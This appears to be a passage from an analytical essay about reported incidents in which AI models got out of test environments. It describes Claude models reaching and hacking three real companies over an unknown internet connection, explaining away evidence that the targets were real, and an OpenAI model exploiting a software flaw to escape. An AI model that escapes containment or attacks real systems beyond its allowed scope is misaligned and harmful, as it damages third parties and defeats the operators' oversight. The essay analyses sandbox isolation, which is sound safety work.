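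Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, describes the models as breaking out of the environment. Anthropic says they used a path that was already open. It has an interest in presenting the problem as a configuration error, and in July it reported that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By August 31 it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. On either account, the environment had an internet connection that its owners didn't know about.

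OpenAI's case is different because its models had to find a software flaw to get out. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4, in which testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, so the model was not isolated to begin with.

None of these cases shows isolation decaying over years. Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests only in February 2025, and nothing in its account suggests that Irregular's environment was once sealed and later gained a connection. The incidents are much better evidence of unverified isolation, where capable organisations believe a network is cut off but haven't tested it. They also provide little evidence about training clusters, because Anthropic runs these tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems.
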